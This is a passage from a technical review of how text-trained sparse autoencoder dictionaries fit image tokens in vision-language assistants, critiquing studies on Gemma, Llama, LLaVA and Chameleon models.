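Kravets and colleagues wanted to change the projector so that image tokens would fit the dictionaries from the start. As a baseline, they trained ordinary projectors without the added dictionary loss. These runs in effect replicate the earlier study on a larger scale.

Kravets and colleagues used three vision encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, each with 256 patches per image. DINOv2 and I-JEPA, unlike CLIP, learned from images alone, and I-JEPA did so by predicting the representations of hidden regions. The language models were the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They analyzed the Gemma models with Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features and the Llama model with Llama Scope dictionaries of 32,768. Each measure used 1,000 examples.

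In both Gemma models, the error and density of image tokens started high and approached those of text tokens only in the final layers, while the match rate rose gradually with depth. The match rate also rose with CLIP and I-JEPA, so the rise does not depend on an encoder trained on captions.

In the DINOv2 version of Gemma 2 2B, the image and text curves met only near the end of the network. This replication supports the general finding that the curves meet late more than the specific estimate of around layer 18, which is best taken as a result for one encoder and one projector.

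Llama behaved differently. Its image tokens stayed dense and poorly reconstructed at every layer, and the match rate remained low throughout. Kravets and colleagues illustrate this with the DINOv2 version and present it as a general finding about the Llama model. Yet the Llama assistants could answer questions about pictures. These are the scores of the ordinary projectors:

| Language model | Encoder | MME perception | GQA | POPE accuracy |
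|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 994 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 942 | 43.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | I-JEPA | 907 | 40.5 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 1,198 | 49.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 1,171 | 47.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | I-JEPA | 1,064 | 44.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 996 | 41.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 1,015 | 41.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | I-JEPA | 884 | 39.6 | 75.6 |

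With DINOv2, the Llama assistant and the one built on Gemma 2 2B had the same POPE accuracy, 76.63 per cent, even though only Gemma's image tokens fit the dictionaries at any layer. A language model can evidently make good use of image tokens that do not fit a text-trained dictionary at any layer. A poor fit therefore does not show that the image information is missing or unusable.

Llama 3.1 8B is several times larger than Gemma 2 2B but does no better with images, and it does clearly worse than Gemma 2 9B, which is close to it in size. The Llama projectors may simply have turned out worse. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, though. Venhoff and colleagues used the same encoder and language model as the first row, with nearly the same training, and scored 39.6 on GQA and 72.6 on POPE, so nearly the same recipe can give results several points apart.

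### Why might Llama differ?

Kravets and colleagues suggest that Llama's internal representation space is harder for a projector to reach without guidance. This mostly restates the result, and their experiment cannot isolate the language model as the cause. Every Gemma run used Gemma Scope and every Llama run used Llama Scope, so the two families differ in their dictionaries as well as their weights. The comparison also includes only one Llama model.

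The text tokens in the same graphs help narrow the possible explanations. In the Gemma runs, the image-token curves eventually meet the text-token curves. In the Llama run they never do, so the same dictionaries, applied to the same model, fit text better than images at every depth. Loading the dictionaries incorrectly or using the wrong scaling constant would have worsened the fit for text tokens too.

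The text curves are also evidence against the mismatch between base and instruct models as the cause of the failure. Both families have this mismatch, and He and colleagues saw a significant loss only at the last of Llama's 32 layers, so the mismatch cannot explain a failure at every layer.

The type of dictionary is a more plausible explanation. Gemma Scope learned its thresholds under a penalty on the number of active features, whereas Llama Scope used Top-K training with 50 features per token and added a fixed threshold afterwards. Kravets and colleagues must have used the fixed-threshold version, because the density differed between images and text. During training, nothing penalised the Llama dictionaries for having a fifty-first feature just below the top-50 cutoff. On unfamiliar inputs, many such features might rise above the threshold together.

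Llama Scope still works on mildly unfamiliar text. He and colleagues trained it on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested it on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. Image tokens differ from the training data much more than long documents do, so this is only weak evidence that Llama Scope would work on image tokens.

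The other half of the same study provides better evidence. When Kravets and colleagues added a dictionary loss to the projector's training, the image tokens fit the Llama dictionaries. The dictionaries can therefore represent image tokens that Llama can use, and a linear projector can produce such tokens. It remains to be explained why ordinary training does not produce them.

#### The length of the image tokens

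One possible explanation is that Llama's image tokens have extremely large norms. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both scaled their training activations by one constant per layer, with slightly different constants, and then built that constant into the dictionary weights. Neither suite rescales each token separately, so an image token with fifty times the norm of a typical text token reaches the encoder fifty times too large. The two families therefore share this scaling method but may differ in the size of their image tokens.

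Krojer and colleagues measured the lengths of token vectors in assistants built on frozen Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B models. Image tokens had longer vectors than text tokens in all of them, often by a factor of 10 to 100. The gap depended heavily on the language model. The longest vectors reached about 1,000 with OLMo, while some exceeded 100,000 with Llama 3 and Qwen2. DINOv2 produced the longest image vectors with every language model, and in the Llama assistants the longest occurred at the input, before the first layer.

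Vectors of that size would activate too many features in a dictionary with fixed thresholds. In the extreme case, the thresholds stop mattering, and a feature is active whenever its encoder direction has any positive overlap with the token's direction. For a token unrelated to the encoder directions, about half the features would be active, which in a Llama Scope dictionary means some 16,000 instead of about 50.

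The length of the Llama token vectors could also explain why they don't improve with depth, since each layer's update would barely change the direction of such long vectors. Training may make the problem worse, since *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* reports growth in norms in a frozen Vicuna, which descends from an earlier Llama model.

Long vectors could explain the low match rate, but only indirectly. Lengthening a vector multiplies all its encoder outputs by the same factor, which hardly changes the ranking of features within that token, so a dog token should still have dog features at the top. However, the match rate takes the three strongest activations from any token, so a few very long token vectors could supply all three, whatever they depicted.

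Krojer and colleagues give another reason to suspect length as a cause of the dictionaries' failure. They compared image tokens with text activations by direction, ignoring length, and found recognisable meaning in 77 per cent of the image tokens from a frozen Llama 3 with DINOv2. This is almost the same pairing on which the dictionaries failed, but the comparison is only suggestive because Krojer and colleagues used a three-layer projector and Llama 3 rather than 3.1.

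However, Li and colleagues examined Ovis 2.5, an assistant that represents images with a learned visual vocabulary. Its visual vectors are about 46 times as long as its text embeddings (64.00 against 1.38), yet the two kinds of token change direction at similar rates from layer to layer. Long vectors therefore do not always change direction slowly, and length may not account for the lack of improvement in Llama.

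Krojer and colleagues did not include Gemma in their comparison, and Kravets and colleagues did not publish token lengths, so the crucial measurement is missing. Unlike Llama, Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention and MLP block as well as the input, which gives it separate control over the size of its updates. It is unknown whether this helps Gemma change the direction of long image tokens.

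Retraining the Llama assistant with a normalisation step after the projector and no dictionary loss would settle much of this with fairly little compute. Li and colleagues did something similar with Llama 3.2 3B. The step brought image-token lengths close to those of text throughout the network, made the two kinds of token change direction at more similar rates, and raised the average over nine benchmarks from 59.0 to 62.0. Their scores on text-only tests also changed, which means their language model was not frozen, so the result does not transfer directly. If the same step lowered the density of image tokens in a frozen Llama assistant to text levels, length would be the main cause. The problem would lie in the tokens' direction if they stayed dense.

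### What the projector has to learn

It may seem strange that a projector could serve the language model well while producing vectors that look nothing like text. The explanation is in how the answer gets its information. Leaving aside the question tokens, an attention head writing to the answer's position adds

$$\sum_i a_i\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{norm}(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is image token $i$, $a_i$ is the attention it receives, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ select what the head reads and determine where it writes. The head ignores any part of the image token that $W_V$ maps to zero, and the normalisation discards the length. A dictionary, on the other hand, must reconstruct the whole vector, including everything that no head uses.

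An image token could therefore contain a component that a few attention heads can use as a representation of "dog", along with much that doesn't affect the answer. The projector's training loss would be low, but the dictionary would still reconstruct the token poorly. Once a head copies the useful component to the answer's position, the language model can continue with its ordinary text features there. The image position never has to become text-like, which would explain how the Llama assistants can work.

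Many matrices could meet this requirement, and which one training produces depends on the task. When Krojer and colleagues replaced captioning with a task that had only two answers, "top" and "bottom", the share of image tokens with recognisable meaning fell by 34 percentage points. The language model was frozen and had not changed, but the projector now only had to convey where an object was, and its output largely stopped resembling descriptive text.

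Because a linear projector is a single matrix, it also cannot map patches to arbitrary points in the language model's input space. Apart from a constant offset, its outputs can vary in no more directions than its inputs have dimensions, which is 1,024 for CLIP and DINOv2. At the input, image tokens can therefore span at most a quarter of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 44 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's. This limit does not explain the split between the families, since the figure for Gemma 2 9B is 29 per cent, close to Llama's.

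### Two accounts of the early layers

Venhoff and colleagues interpret late alignment as a fundamental mismatch between the vision encoder and the early layers of the language model. On this view, the projector's target is either wrong or unreachable, and the language model needs many layers to compensate. They suggest that encouraging earlier alignment might make training more efficient.

Another possible explanation for the difference is that early-layer dictionaries contain many features for particular words. The image token for a patch of brown fur may represent colour, texture and perhaps the idea of a dog, but not the word "dog", "fur" or "brown". A dictionary of word features would reconstruct that token badly even if the projector worked perfectly. Later-layer dictionaries also contain topic features, which can apply to images as well as text.

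Krojer and colleagues have evidence that fits this second account. In their frozen assistants, a text token's similarity to its own input embedding often dropped below 0.4 by layer 4, while image tokens often kept a similarity above 0.8 into the middle layers. Even at the input, the image tokens were closest to text activations from the middle layers, not to word embeddings. If Gemma 2 behaves the same way, the fit may improve with depth largely because the text representations change, and hence the dictionaries, rather than because the model translates the image tokens.

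Word identity explains the first few layers well but is a poor explanation for the next dozen. If text tokens have lost most of their resemblance to single words by layer 4, the fit should improve soon afterwards, but in Gemma 2 2B it did not converge until around layer 18 or later. The length of the image token vectors could account for some of the remaining delay. Next-word prediction could too, because the language model prepares a prediction at every position, including the image positions, which would draw all tokens towards similar features near the end of the network.

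Neither account predicts the Llama result. Llama's middle and late dictionaries have many features for topics, so if the word-identity account were right, the image tokens should eventually have fit those dictionaries. If the problem were an early mismatch, Llama would still have had more than twenty layers in which to recover, as Gemma apparently does.

Training that forces image tokens to fit the early dictionaries should improve the answers if the early misfit is a defect, and make them worse if it only reflects the difference between a patch and a word. When Kravets and colleagues tried this, Gemma 2 2B generally became slightly worse on the benchmarks and Llama 3.1 8B became better on most of them.

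## Recognising image content from text features in a tuned assistant

Visual instruction tuning usually changes the language model as well as the projector, so a text-trained dictionary describes an earlier version of the model. In *Are SAE features from the Base Model still meaningful to LLaVA?*, a 2024 work-in-progress post shared for a lab meeting, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tried such dictionaries on a tuned assistant. They looked at the labels of the features that fire on particular kinds of picture, then trained a simple classifier on the features. The labels are better evidence than the classifier results, although the post's main claim rests on the classifier.

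### Two rounds of fine-tuning

The assistant was Intel's llava-gemma-2b. *LLaVA-Gemma* (Hinck, Olson and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe close to that of LLaVA-1.5, in which the second stage trains the language model along with the projector, so the assistant is tuned. It is also fairly capable. With a CLIP encoder it scored 85.0 per cent on POPE and 53.1 on GQA, well ahead of the frozen assistant that Venhoff and colleagues built.

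The dictionaries came from the base version of Gemma v1 2B, whereas Hinck and colleagues started from the instruct version. The assistant is therefore two rounds of training away from the model behind the dictionaries, and Kissane and colleagues had found that the first round alone stopped the dictionaries from transferring on text.

A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested a dictionary after a second round of finetuning. The dictionary was the layer 6 one that Chen and colleagues used, and the model was a copy of the instruct model further trained on Python code. On ordinary web text, explained variance fell from 0.97 in the base model to −10.27 in this copy, an FVU above 11, which is far worse than guessing the average vector every time.

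Even so, about a tenth of a sample of 1,000 features kept much the same activation pattern as in the base model, with a correlation above 0.8. According to the project's write-up, this could be noise. If it is real, it would explain how a dictionary that cannot reconstruct a model's activations might still have a working feature for sea animals. It would also mean that many of the other labels were no longer reliable, and a list of active features doesn't show which ones.

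The dictionaries also differ in quality. Joseph Bloom, who trained them, called them a "quick and dirty" release in *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, on Hugging Face. Bloom thinks that up to 7,000 of the 16,384 features at layer 6 may be dead, never firing on text, compared with fewer than 200 at layer 12. In the Python model, nearly all the dead features at layer 6 fired, though only weakly. A feature that never fired on text cannot have a meaningful text label, so if image tokens also activate these features, layer 6 will look worse than layer 12 for reasons unrelated to depth.

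### Labels for dolphins, skyscrapers, boys and clouds

Chen and colleagues used 100 images from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels, and the assistant spreads it over 576 image tokens, so one token covers fewer than two of the original pixels. If a single token carries information about a dolphin, the vision encoder must have gathered that information from other parts of the picture.

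Chen and colleagues removed every feature with more than 1,000 occurrences in the whole set, then listed the two features that occurred in the most images of a class. This table gives the first of the two for the four classes that they published, with the number of images out of 100:

| Layer | Dolphin | Skyscraper | Boy | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | property listings and offices (11) | sports teams and community groups (17) | possessive pronouns (4) |
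| 6 | the book title *The Blue Zones* (25) | magnification and inspection (32) | interior design (52) | weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | underwater animals and marine research (88) | physical structures or buildings (68) | traditional clothing (87) | aerial activities (62) |
| 12 | ocean animals and their habitats (77) | buildings and structures (87) | clothing (89) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |
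| 12, instruct dictionary | the ocean (60) | architecture (78) | monitoring and parental care (88) | the word "cloud" (80) |

The labels fit better at deeper layers. If we count generously and include the second feature for each class, one label in eight fits at layer 0, four in eight at layer 6, and about 20 of 24 at layers 10 and 12 together. At layer 0, the same feature, for sports teams and community organisations, appears in the top two for skyscrapers, boys and clouds.

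Layer 10 is a little over halfway through Gemma 2B's 18 layers, slightly before the two-thirds point where Venhoff and colleagues' measures converged. The difference means little, because Bloom's release has no dictionaries for layers 7 to 9 and the measures are not the same.

The filter for common features also serves as a partial control, though Chen and colleagues do not point this out. If each occurrence is one image, the layer 10 feature for underwater animals occurs in 88 dolphin pictures and at most 1,000 pictures altogether. That leaves at most 912 of the other 9,900 pictures, or about 9 per cent, and some of those will show whales, seals and sharks. The feature is therefore much more common in dolphin pictures than in the rest, and chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

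A reliable feature can still have the wrong label. At layer 10, a feature labelled as ageing skin and skin conditions occurred in 59 of the 100 cloud pictures, and one labelled as character names and storytelling occurred in 62 of the skyscraper pictures. By the same arithmetic, both must occur more often in those classes than in the rest of the collection, so something in the pictures other than what their labels describe activates them.

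The instruct dictionary at layer 12 is a rough check on the base-model mismatch, because its training data came from the instruct model, which is only one round of fine-tuning away from the assistant. If chat training had made the base dictionary's labels unreliable, the instruct dictionary should do clearly better, but it doesn't. Its top features occur in fewer dolphin, skyscraper and cloud pictures than the base dictionary's do, and its second feature for boys is labelled as relating to political issues and personal beliefs. These counts cannot settle which dictionary fits better, though, because two dictionaries can divide up the same concepts differently.

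#### Cloud computing

The oddest result is a layer 12 feature labelled as terms for cloud computing and infrastructure, which occurred in 89 of the 100 cloud pictures. The feature may represent the word "cloud" in any sense, with a label that is too narrow, perhaps because the strongest web examples it was based on happen to concern computing. The instruct dictionary has a feature for "the word 'cloud' in various contexts", which suggests that the model represents the word in this general way.

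Another possibility is that the feature does represent cloud computing, and the assistant confuses the two senses of "cloud" when it processes a picture. Checking whether the feature activates on sentences about the weather would help to decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

Either way, the label would mislead anyone who took it literally, but it is still good evidence that the image tokens have taken on something from language. Clouds and data centres look nothing alike, and the obvious link between them is the English word "cloud". A feature that only detected white shapes on a blue background probably wouldn't have this label.

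Four classes are a small sample from 100, although Chen and colleagues say they chose both high-performing and underperforming ones. They had no independent judge and did not compare the labels with those from other classes. Venhoff and colleagues ran text-only prompts through the frozen assistant, but Chen and colleagues did not run text about dolphins through the tuned one. Doing so would show whether the ocean features still work on text after tuning, and so separate the effect of changed weights from that of an unfamiliar input.

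### Classifying images from the features

For the second test, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name an image's class from its dictionary features. They combined the tokens by adding up each feature's activations, sometimes keeping only the strongest few features on each token first. They also tried binarised activations, which record only whether a feature is on or off. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, a later paper from the same group, write the two steps as

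$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t, \qquad F_{\mathrm{bin}}[i] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F[i] > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f_t$ holds the feature strengths on token $t$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. An image becomes a list of 16,384 ones and zeros. With 576 tokens, a feature needs an average strength of only about 0.002 to count as on, so the classifier can use very weak activations, for which labels are least reliable.

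The score is macro F1. For each class it combines precision $P$, the share of images given that class that really belong to it, with recall $R$, the share of the class that the classifier finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The macro score is the average over all 100 classes, and random guessing would give about 0.01.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the end-of-image token | 0.48 |
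| ResNet, a standard image classifier | 0.75 |
| LLaVA | 0.83 |
| The assistant's vision encoder | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues write that the dictionary features "nearly recovered" the encoder's performance, and their summary puts it at nearly 100 per cent, but their text gives no exact figure. The only exact number they report comes from an unfinished run on ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, where layer 6 reached 0.49.

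Of layers 6, 10 and 17, layer 10 did best. Layer 6 was moderately good but needed more features, while layer 17, the last in the model, did worse. Adding up all the activations, or keeping the top 50 per token, worked better than keeping ten or fewer. Binarising the features helped most when few were available. The classifier still worked well with binarised features from layers 6 and 10 when trained on only a tenth of the images.

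Chen and colleagues attribute the drop at layer 17 to specialisation for the model's own task. This is plausible because layer 17 is the last layer, and its output is used to predict the next word. The weaker result at layer 6 could be due to the many dead features in that dictionary. Training a classifier on the raw residual stream at each layer would help show whether the weaker results come from the dictionaries or from the model's own representations.

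#### An unfair baseline

The two classifiers receive different inputs, so the gap between 0.48 for the probe and about 0.85 for the dictionary classifier does not by itself show that the dictionary is better. The probe uses the 2,048 numbers at a single position after the image, while the dictionary classifier uses 16,384 numbers that summarise hundreds of tokens. The end-of-image token is unlikely to hold all the information about a picture, since later positions can attend to the image tokens directly.

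Results on text suggest that the pooling matters a lot. Gallifant and colleagues also compared pooled dictionary features with a probe on the last token for classifying toxic messages in several languages. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the pooled features scored 0.794 and the probe scored 0.792. The dictionary's advantage almost disappears on this task, where the last token is more likely to summarise what came before it.

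Two necessary baselines are missing. The first is the same classifier trained on the average of the raw image-token vectors. The dictionary computes its features from those vectors, so it cannot add information about the picture, but it can make the information easier for a linear classifier to use by switching features on and off at each token before pooling. A random dictionary of the same size can do this too, so it is the second baseline. Without both scores, readers cannot tell how much of the result depends on what the dictionary learned from text.

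Even beating both baselines in a fair comparison would not show that the labels are right. The classifier never uses them, so shuffling all 16,384 labels would leave every score unchanged. The feature labelled as ageing skin may be useful for recognising clouds. The result does show that information about the image's class survives the projector and the layers up to layer 10, in a form that the features preserve. That is useful to know but not very surprising, since LLaVA's score of 0.83 indicates that this kind of assistant keeps most of the encoder's class information.

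### The 2025 paper

Gallifant and colleagues' paper is mostly about text but includes one short experiment on images. They replaced Intel's assistant with PaliGemma 2, Google's image assistant built on Gemma 2, and used Gemma Scope dictionaries. They classified images from CIFAR-100, as well as 102 kinds of flower and 20 Indian dishes. The best method was again to add up the activations and then binarise them. They present the scores only in a chart, describe the work as preliminary and call for a fuller study. The appendix reprints the earlier post's lists for dolphins, skyscrapers, boys and clouds.

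The experiment makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one assistant or of Bloom's rough dictionaries. But the paper still gives no score for pooled raw activations or a random dictionary on images, and nobody checked the labels for PaliGemma 2. The experiment also adds a new uncertainty, because Gallifant and colleagues ran the dictionary on activations from pairs of images and text but do not specify the text. Unlike LLaVA's image tokens, PaliGemma's can attend to the prompt, so any hint about the class in the prompt could reach them too.

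The abstract describes the transfer to images as "zero-shot", but this applies only to the dictionary, because the classifier was trained on labelled images. In the same paper, Gallifant and colleagues ran a much stronger test of transfer between languages. They trained a toxicity classifier on English messages and applied it to other languages, where F1 was 15 to 20 per cent lower than with training in the language itself. The equivalent for images would be to train on written descriptions of dolphins and skyscrapers, then test on photographs. Such a classifier could succeed only if the features responded to the same things in words and in pictures.

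*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) comes closer to that comparison in an exploratory test on LLaVA-1.5. For each ImageNet class examined, it compared the 1 per cent of features most active on pictures of the class with the 1 per cent most active on text about it, and found consistent overlap for most classes. This overlap is evidence of shared meaning only if it exceeds the overlap between pictures of the class and text about other classes.

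## Comparing dictionaries before and after visual instruction tuning

Chen and colleagues' test of a tuned assistant could not separate the effect of its new weights from the effect of an unfamiliar kind of input. Comparing dictionaries can help separate the two. One method is to train one dictionary on the original language model and another on the finished assistant, using the same text for both, so that any difference in performance comes mainly from the weights. Another is to train the original dictionary further on the assistant's activations and measure how far each feature moves.

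### Mistral before and after image training

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, made the first kind of comparison. Their assistant was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 built on the language model Mistral-7B. They trained three dictionaries at layer 16, halfway through the network:

| Dictionary | Source of activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, text | Mistral-7B | the Pile, a large text collection |
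| Assistant, text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | the Pile |
| Assistant, image-text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Obelics, web documents with their images |

The first two dictionaries differ only in the model's weights, and the last two only in the data. Each has 65,536 features and was trained on about 123 million tokens, a small number for a dictionary trained from scratch. *Line of Sight* (2025), which also describes a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT's image and text tokens, reports using 1.5 billion tokens.

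Lou and colleagues tested the dictionaries on Mistral with text, on the assistant with text, and on the assistant with images and text. They define their score, reconstruction loss, as squared error. But their charts include a bar for the original activations, whose squared error would be zero, so the bars probably show the next-word loss after splicing. The scale also fits next-word loss, since it runs to about 10 and guessing evenly among 32,000 vocabulary entries gives a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$.

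The two text-trained dictionaries had nearly the same loss in all three tests. The image-text dictionary's loss was much lower, at 38.3 per cent of the text-trained dictionary's in the assistant and 50.6 per cent in the language model. Lou and colleagues describe its results as close to the original model's, with a largest relative gap of 67.28 per cent. That description is generous, because if the original loss were 2, a 67 per cent increase would nearly quadruple the model's perplexity.

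The near-tie between the text-trained dictionaries suggests that image training did not change Mistral's middle layer much, at least in ways these dictionaries can detect. Mistral is also a favourable case, since Kissane and colleagues had already found that its dictionaries work almost as well after chat training.

The plain-text result in Mistral makes the near-tie less convincing. A dictionary trained on Mistral's own text activations should do well there, yet it had about twice the loss of one trained on a different model with images. The text-trained dictionaries were probably weak, and two weak dictionaries could score similarly even if the model had changed a lot.

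The image-text dictionary also activated more features, averaging 192.5 per token against 94.5 for the text-trained one. Lou and colleagues attribute the extra features to the image tokens, but a dictionary that uses twice as many features can usually reconstruct more, so a fair comparison would train both to activate the same number per token.

The image-text test also does not isolate the image tokens. If the researchers replaced the activations at every position, as is usual, the loss includes errors on both the image and the surrounding words.

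#### Feature counts within a picture

Lou and colleagues also used the image-text dictionary to decide which parts of a picture to keep. In one method, they ranked the patches by how many features each activated. In a photograph of a dog, the top quarter of the patches were almost all on the dog. They then tested classification on ImageNet using only a quarter of each picture. With this method and two of the three others they tried, accuracy stayed close to 70 per cent, well above the result for random patches.

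Activation density is harder to use as a measure of misfit because a patch that shows part of a dog may activate more features than a patch of plain wall simply because it contains more to describe. An average over all the image tokens cannot distinguish this from a poor fit, so a study of density should also show where in the picture the dense tokens are.

For another method, Lou and colleagues measured whether each feature responds to similar activations from words and images. They took the five text tokens and five image tokens that activated the feature most strongly, paired them by rank, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

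$$\omega_f = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

Here $t_i$ and $v_i$ are the text and image activations. Across versions of the assistant fine-tuned on different selections of data, the average score had a correlation of 0.84 with benchmark performance. Some similarity is built into the measure, because two vectors that strongly activate the same feature must both overlap with its encoder direction. A more informative comparison would use text and image tokens that activate different features.

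### A text-trained dictionary in Chameleon

Lou and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Chameleon-7B, which converts a picture into entries from a fixed visual vocabulary and processes them alongside words. Unlike LLaVA-style models, it has no projector.

A dictionary trained on Chameleon's text activated an average of 24,757.6 features per token, or 19 per cent of its 131,072 features, compared with 50.1 for the image-text dictionary. Replacing the activations with the text-trained dictionary's reconstructions was also worse than replacing them with zeros. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the many visual tokens absent from the dictionary's training data.

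Their results for Anole-7B, a version of Chameleon that can also generate images, do not quite fit this explanation. Anole's text-trained dictionary also did worse than zeros, but it activated only 62.1 features per token. If unfamiliar visual tokens alone could activate 24,758 features in Chameleon, they should have had a similar effect in such a closely related model. Something particular to the Chameleon dictionary, such as an unlucky training run, may have contributed. The Anole result also shows that a dictionary can activate a normal number of features and still produce a useless reconstruction.

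LLaVA-NeXT's text-trained dictionary had no such sharp increase in features. Depth could account for some of the difference, since the Chameleon dictionaries are at layer 8 and the LLaVA-NeXT ones at layer 16. A LLaVA-style model may also make image tokens more like text than Chameleon does, because its language model was first trained on text alone.

### Training Llama Scope further on an assistant

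Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, took the second approach and adapted existing dictionaries. They studied LLaVA-MORE, which combines a CLIP encoder with a tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the Llama Scope dictionaries, which have 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and restored the strict Top-K rule with 50 active features per token. They then trained the dictionaries on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs in the standard question-answering set VQAv2.

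Each sequence contained 575 image tokens followed by text. Naghashyar and colleagues trained one set of dictionaries on all the positions, one on the image positions and one on the text positions. The assistant processed the same full sequences every time, and only the positions that counted towards the dictionary's loss differed. As a control, they trained a fourth set on all positions from random starting values. This table gives the FVU on held-out data after training, over the 32 layers:

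| Positions trained on | Start | Mean FVU | Lowest layer | Highest layer | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 3.2 |
| All | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 31.6 |
| Image | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.123 | 28.4 |
| All | random | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.198 | 31.6 |

Each dictionary was probably scored on the same kind of positions it was trained on. The 0.005 in the first row would then measure how well the text dictionary reconstructs words when an image is present, not how well it reconstructs image tokens. The result for image tokens would be 0.037. The score for all positions fits this reading. Image tokens make up 90 per cent of the full sequences, and an average of 0.037 and 0.005 weighted accordingly is 0.034, close to the 0.032 for all positions.

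The text score is also remarkably low. For comparison, the course project's dictionary for Gemma had an FVU of 0.03 on web text in the model it was trained on. Repetition may explain the low score. There are about 64 text tokens per pair, but VQAv2 questions are only a few words long, so a fixed prompt template probably supplies most of the tokens. A dictionary can learn to reconstruct the same few dozen tokens very well.

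Another possible reason is a few extremely long vectors. Suppose a sequence has 63 ordinary text tokens, each at a squared distance of 10 from the average, and one start-of-text marker at a squared distance of 10,000. A dictionary that reconstructs the marker perfectly but misses half the variance of every other token has an FVU of

$$\frac{63 \times 5}{63 \times 10 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

Without the marker, the FVU would be 0.5. Image tokens with very large norms could likewise make the FVU on images look better than it is, so it needs to be checked without the abnormal tokens, as Kissane and colleagues did in most of their tests on text.

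#### Fit before and after adaptation

These scores were measured after further training, so they don't show how well the original Llama Scope dictionaries fit LLaVA-MORE's image tokens. The error at the start of training, before any feature has changed, does show this. Naghashyar and colleagues plot the training curves for each layer but summarise only the final values. They report that the error at text positions began slightly high in the first few layers and fell to nearly zero almost at once, while the error at image positions fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

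Further training can hide a misfit between a dictionary's original features and image tokens. If the dictionary has no feature for brown fur, training can change a rarely used feature to represent it, and the dictionary can then reconstruct the patch well. The low error after training shows that 50 features per token are enough to describe most of the variance in image tokens, but not that the original 32,768 text features were the right ones.

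The random control also shows that explaining 96.8 per cent of the variance does not prove that image tokens consist of text features. The dictionary that started from Llama Scope reached that score, but one that had never processed text before this experiment still reached 95 per cent. Starting from Llama Scope removed about a third of the remaining error, which is a worthwhile improvement.

Running the original dictionaries with Llama Scope's fixed thresholds would also have been useful, because the strict Top-K rule hides the excess density that Kravets and colleagues found with a frozen Llama 3.1 8B.

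### How far the features rotate

To find out which features had changed, Naghashyar and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction before and after the further training. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$c_f = \frac{v_f^{\text{before}} \cdot v_f^{\text{after}}}{\|v_f^{\text{before}}\|\,\|v_f^{\text{after}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction has not changed, 0.9 means it has turned by about 26 degrees, and 0.5 means it has turned by 60 degrees. Two unrelated directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions have a cosine very close to 0. The comparison is possible because the adapted dictionary starts as a copy of the original, so each feature has the same number in both. Naghashyar and colleagues adopted this approach, called stage-wise model diffing, from earlier work on text models.

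When dictionaries initialized from Llama Scope were trained on text positions, their features stayed close to their original directions at every layer. Training on image positions or on the full sequence rotated the features far in the early layers but much less in the later ones. Randomly initialized dictionaries stayed unrelated to Llama Scope throughout, as expected.

This result also shows late alignment, but in a tuned assistant and with a different measure. The learning rate does not explain the pattern, because a later paper from the same group says the rate was the same at every layer.

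The result appears to conflict with that of Kravets and colleagues, who found no improvement with depth in the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They froze the model's weights, whereas LLaVA-MORE's visual instruction tuning updated them, perhaps bringing image tokens closer to text features in the later layers. But the two assistants also have different projectors and training data, and features can rotate very little even where reconstruction remains poor. Running the unchanged dictionaries on LLaVA-MORE's image tokens, with the measures Kravets and colleagues used, would show whether the results disagree.

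A high cosine can also mean that a feature was simply not updated. Under a Top-K rule, training on a token normally updates only the 50 strongest features, so a feature that never ranks among them would keep its original direction and score a perfect 1. Naghashyar and colleagues found that nearly half the features were never active on the text positions, which raises the average cosine for that dictionary regardless of how tuning changed the model.

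The text-position dictionaries were also trained on a tenth as many tokens as the others, so training had less opportunity to change them. A fairer comparison would use the same number of text and image tokens and average the cosine only over features that were active during training. These problems affect the contrast between text and image positions more than the contrast between early and late layers, which used the same sequences.

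### "Vision-preferring" features on words

Naghashyar and colleagues wanted to use rotation to identify features that image training had changed. They called a feature adapted if it met two conditions. Its cosine had to be in the lowest quarter, and it had to have some "visual energy", which they define as its average squared strength on image-question inputs:

$$E_v(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_f^2\right]$$

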